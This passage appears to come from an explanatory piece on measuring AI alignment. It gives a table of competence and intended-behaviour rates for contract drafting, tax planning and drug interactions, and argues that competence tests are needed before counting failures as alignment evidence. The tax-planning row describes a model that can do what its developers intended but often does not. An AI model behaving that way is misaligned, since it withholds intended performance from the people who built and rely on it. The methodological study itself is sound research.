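| Contract drafting | 85% | 82% | Alignment has extended to this domain |
| Tax planning | 80% | 35% | The model can do what its developers intended but often doesn't |
| Drug interactions | 30% | 27% | The model usually can't do the task, so the test says little about its alignment |

Without the competence test, tax planning and drug interactions would look like similar alignment failures. Only tax planning supports Claim 2, and the experimenter should leave drug interactions out of the count until the model is good enough at them for its choices to be evidence about its alignment.
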